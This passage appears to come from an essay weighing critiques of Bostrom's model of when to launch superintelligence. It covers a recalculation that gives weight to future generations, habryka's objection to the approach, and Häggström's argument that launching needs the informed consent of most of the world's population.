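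In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström pointed out that the reply about relatives covers only people who are already alive. He also cares about future generations, and Bostrom's calculation gives that concern no weight. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes a related difference between death and extinction. Someone who isn't purely selfish can partly make up for their own death by having children, but extinction makes this impossible.

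One reader reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls 10% a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. The longer delay cut life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. The best launch date moved back by at least four years for every combination of risk and safety progress in Bostrom's basic delay model. The reader also found a mistake in Bostrom's result for an initial risk of 95% that falls 1% a year. The best delay in that case is about 31 years, not 14.

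The commenter habryka rejected the whole approach. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. He also thought almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive went on to have a happy life. Bostrom answered that governments still come closer to serving their current citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. He added that he did not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete account of ethics but thought it might be part of a better one.

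Bostrom is probably right about how governments behave, but habryka's example requires only that people give future generations some weight. The test with a 10% sacrifice suggests that even a modest weight can change the best launch date by years.

### Consent

Unlike patients, who can refuse surgery, most people would have no say in the launch of a superintelligence. Häggström argued that developers should first get the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and criticised Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He expected most people to refuse even a small risk of extinction in exchange for a 1,000-year life. He also feared that policymakers would treat the paper as a guide to action despite its disclaimers.

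Kulveit had similar worries. Bostrom replied that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision without settling who should make it. He thought the decision would probably not come from the most legitimate process anyway, and accepted that people might well quote the paper misleadingly.

His reply justifies doing the calculation, but an average over the whole population can't replace consent, because people's interests differ. If superintelligence added 20 years to everyone's life, an 80-year-old with 8.5 years left would gain life expectancy from a launch at any risk below 70%. A 30-year-old with 48 years left would gain only at a risk below 29%. At a risk of 50%, launching would reduce the 30-year-old's life expectancy, while a long pause would deny the 80-year-old a gamble they might have chosen to take.
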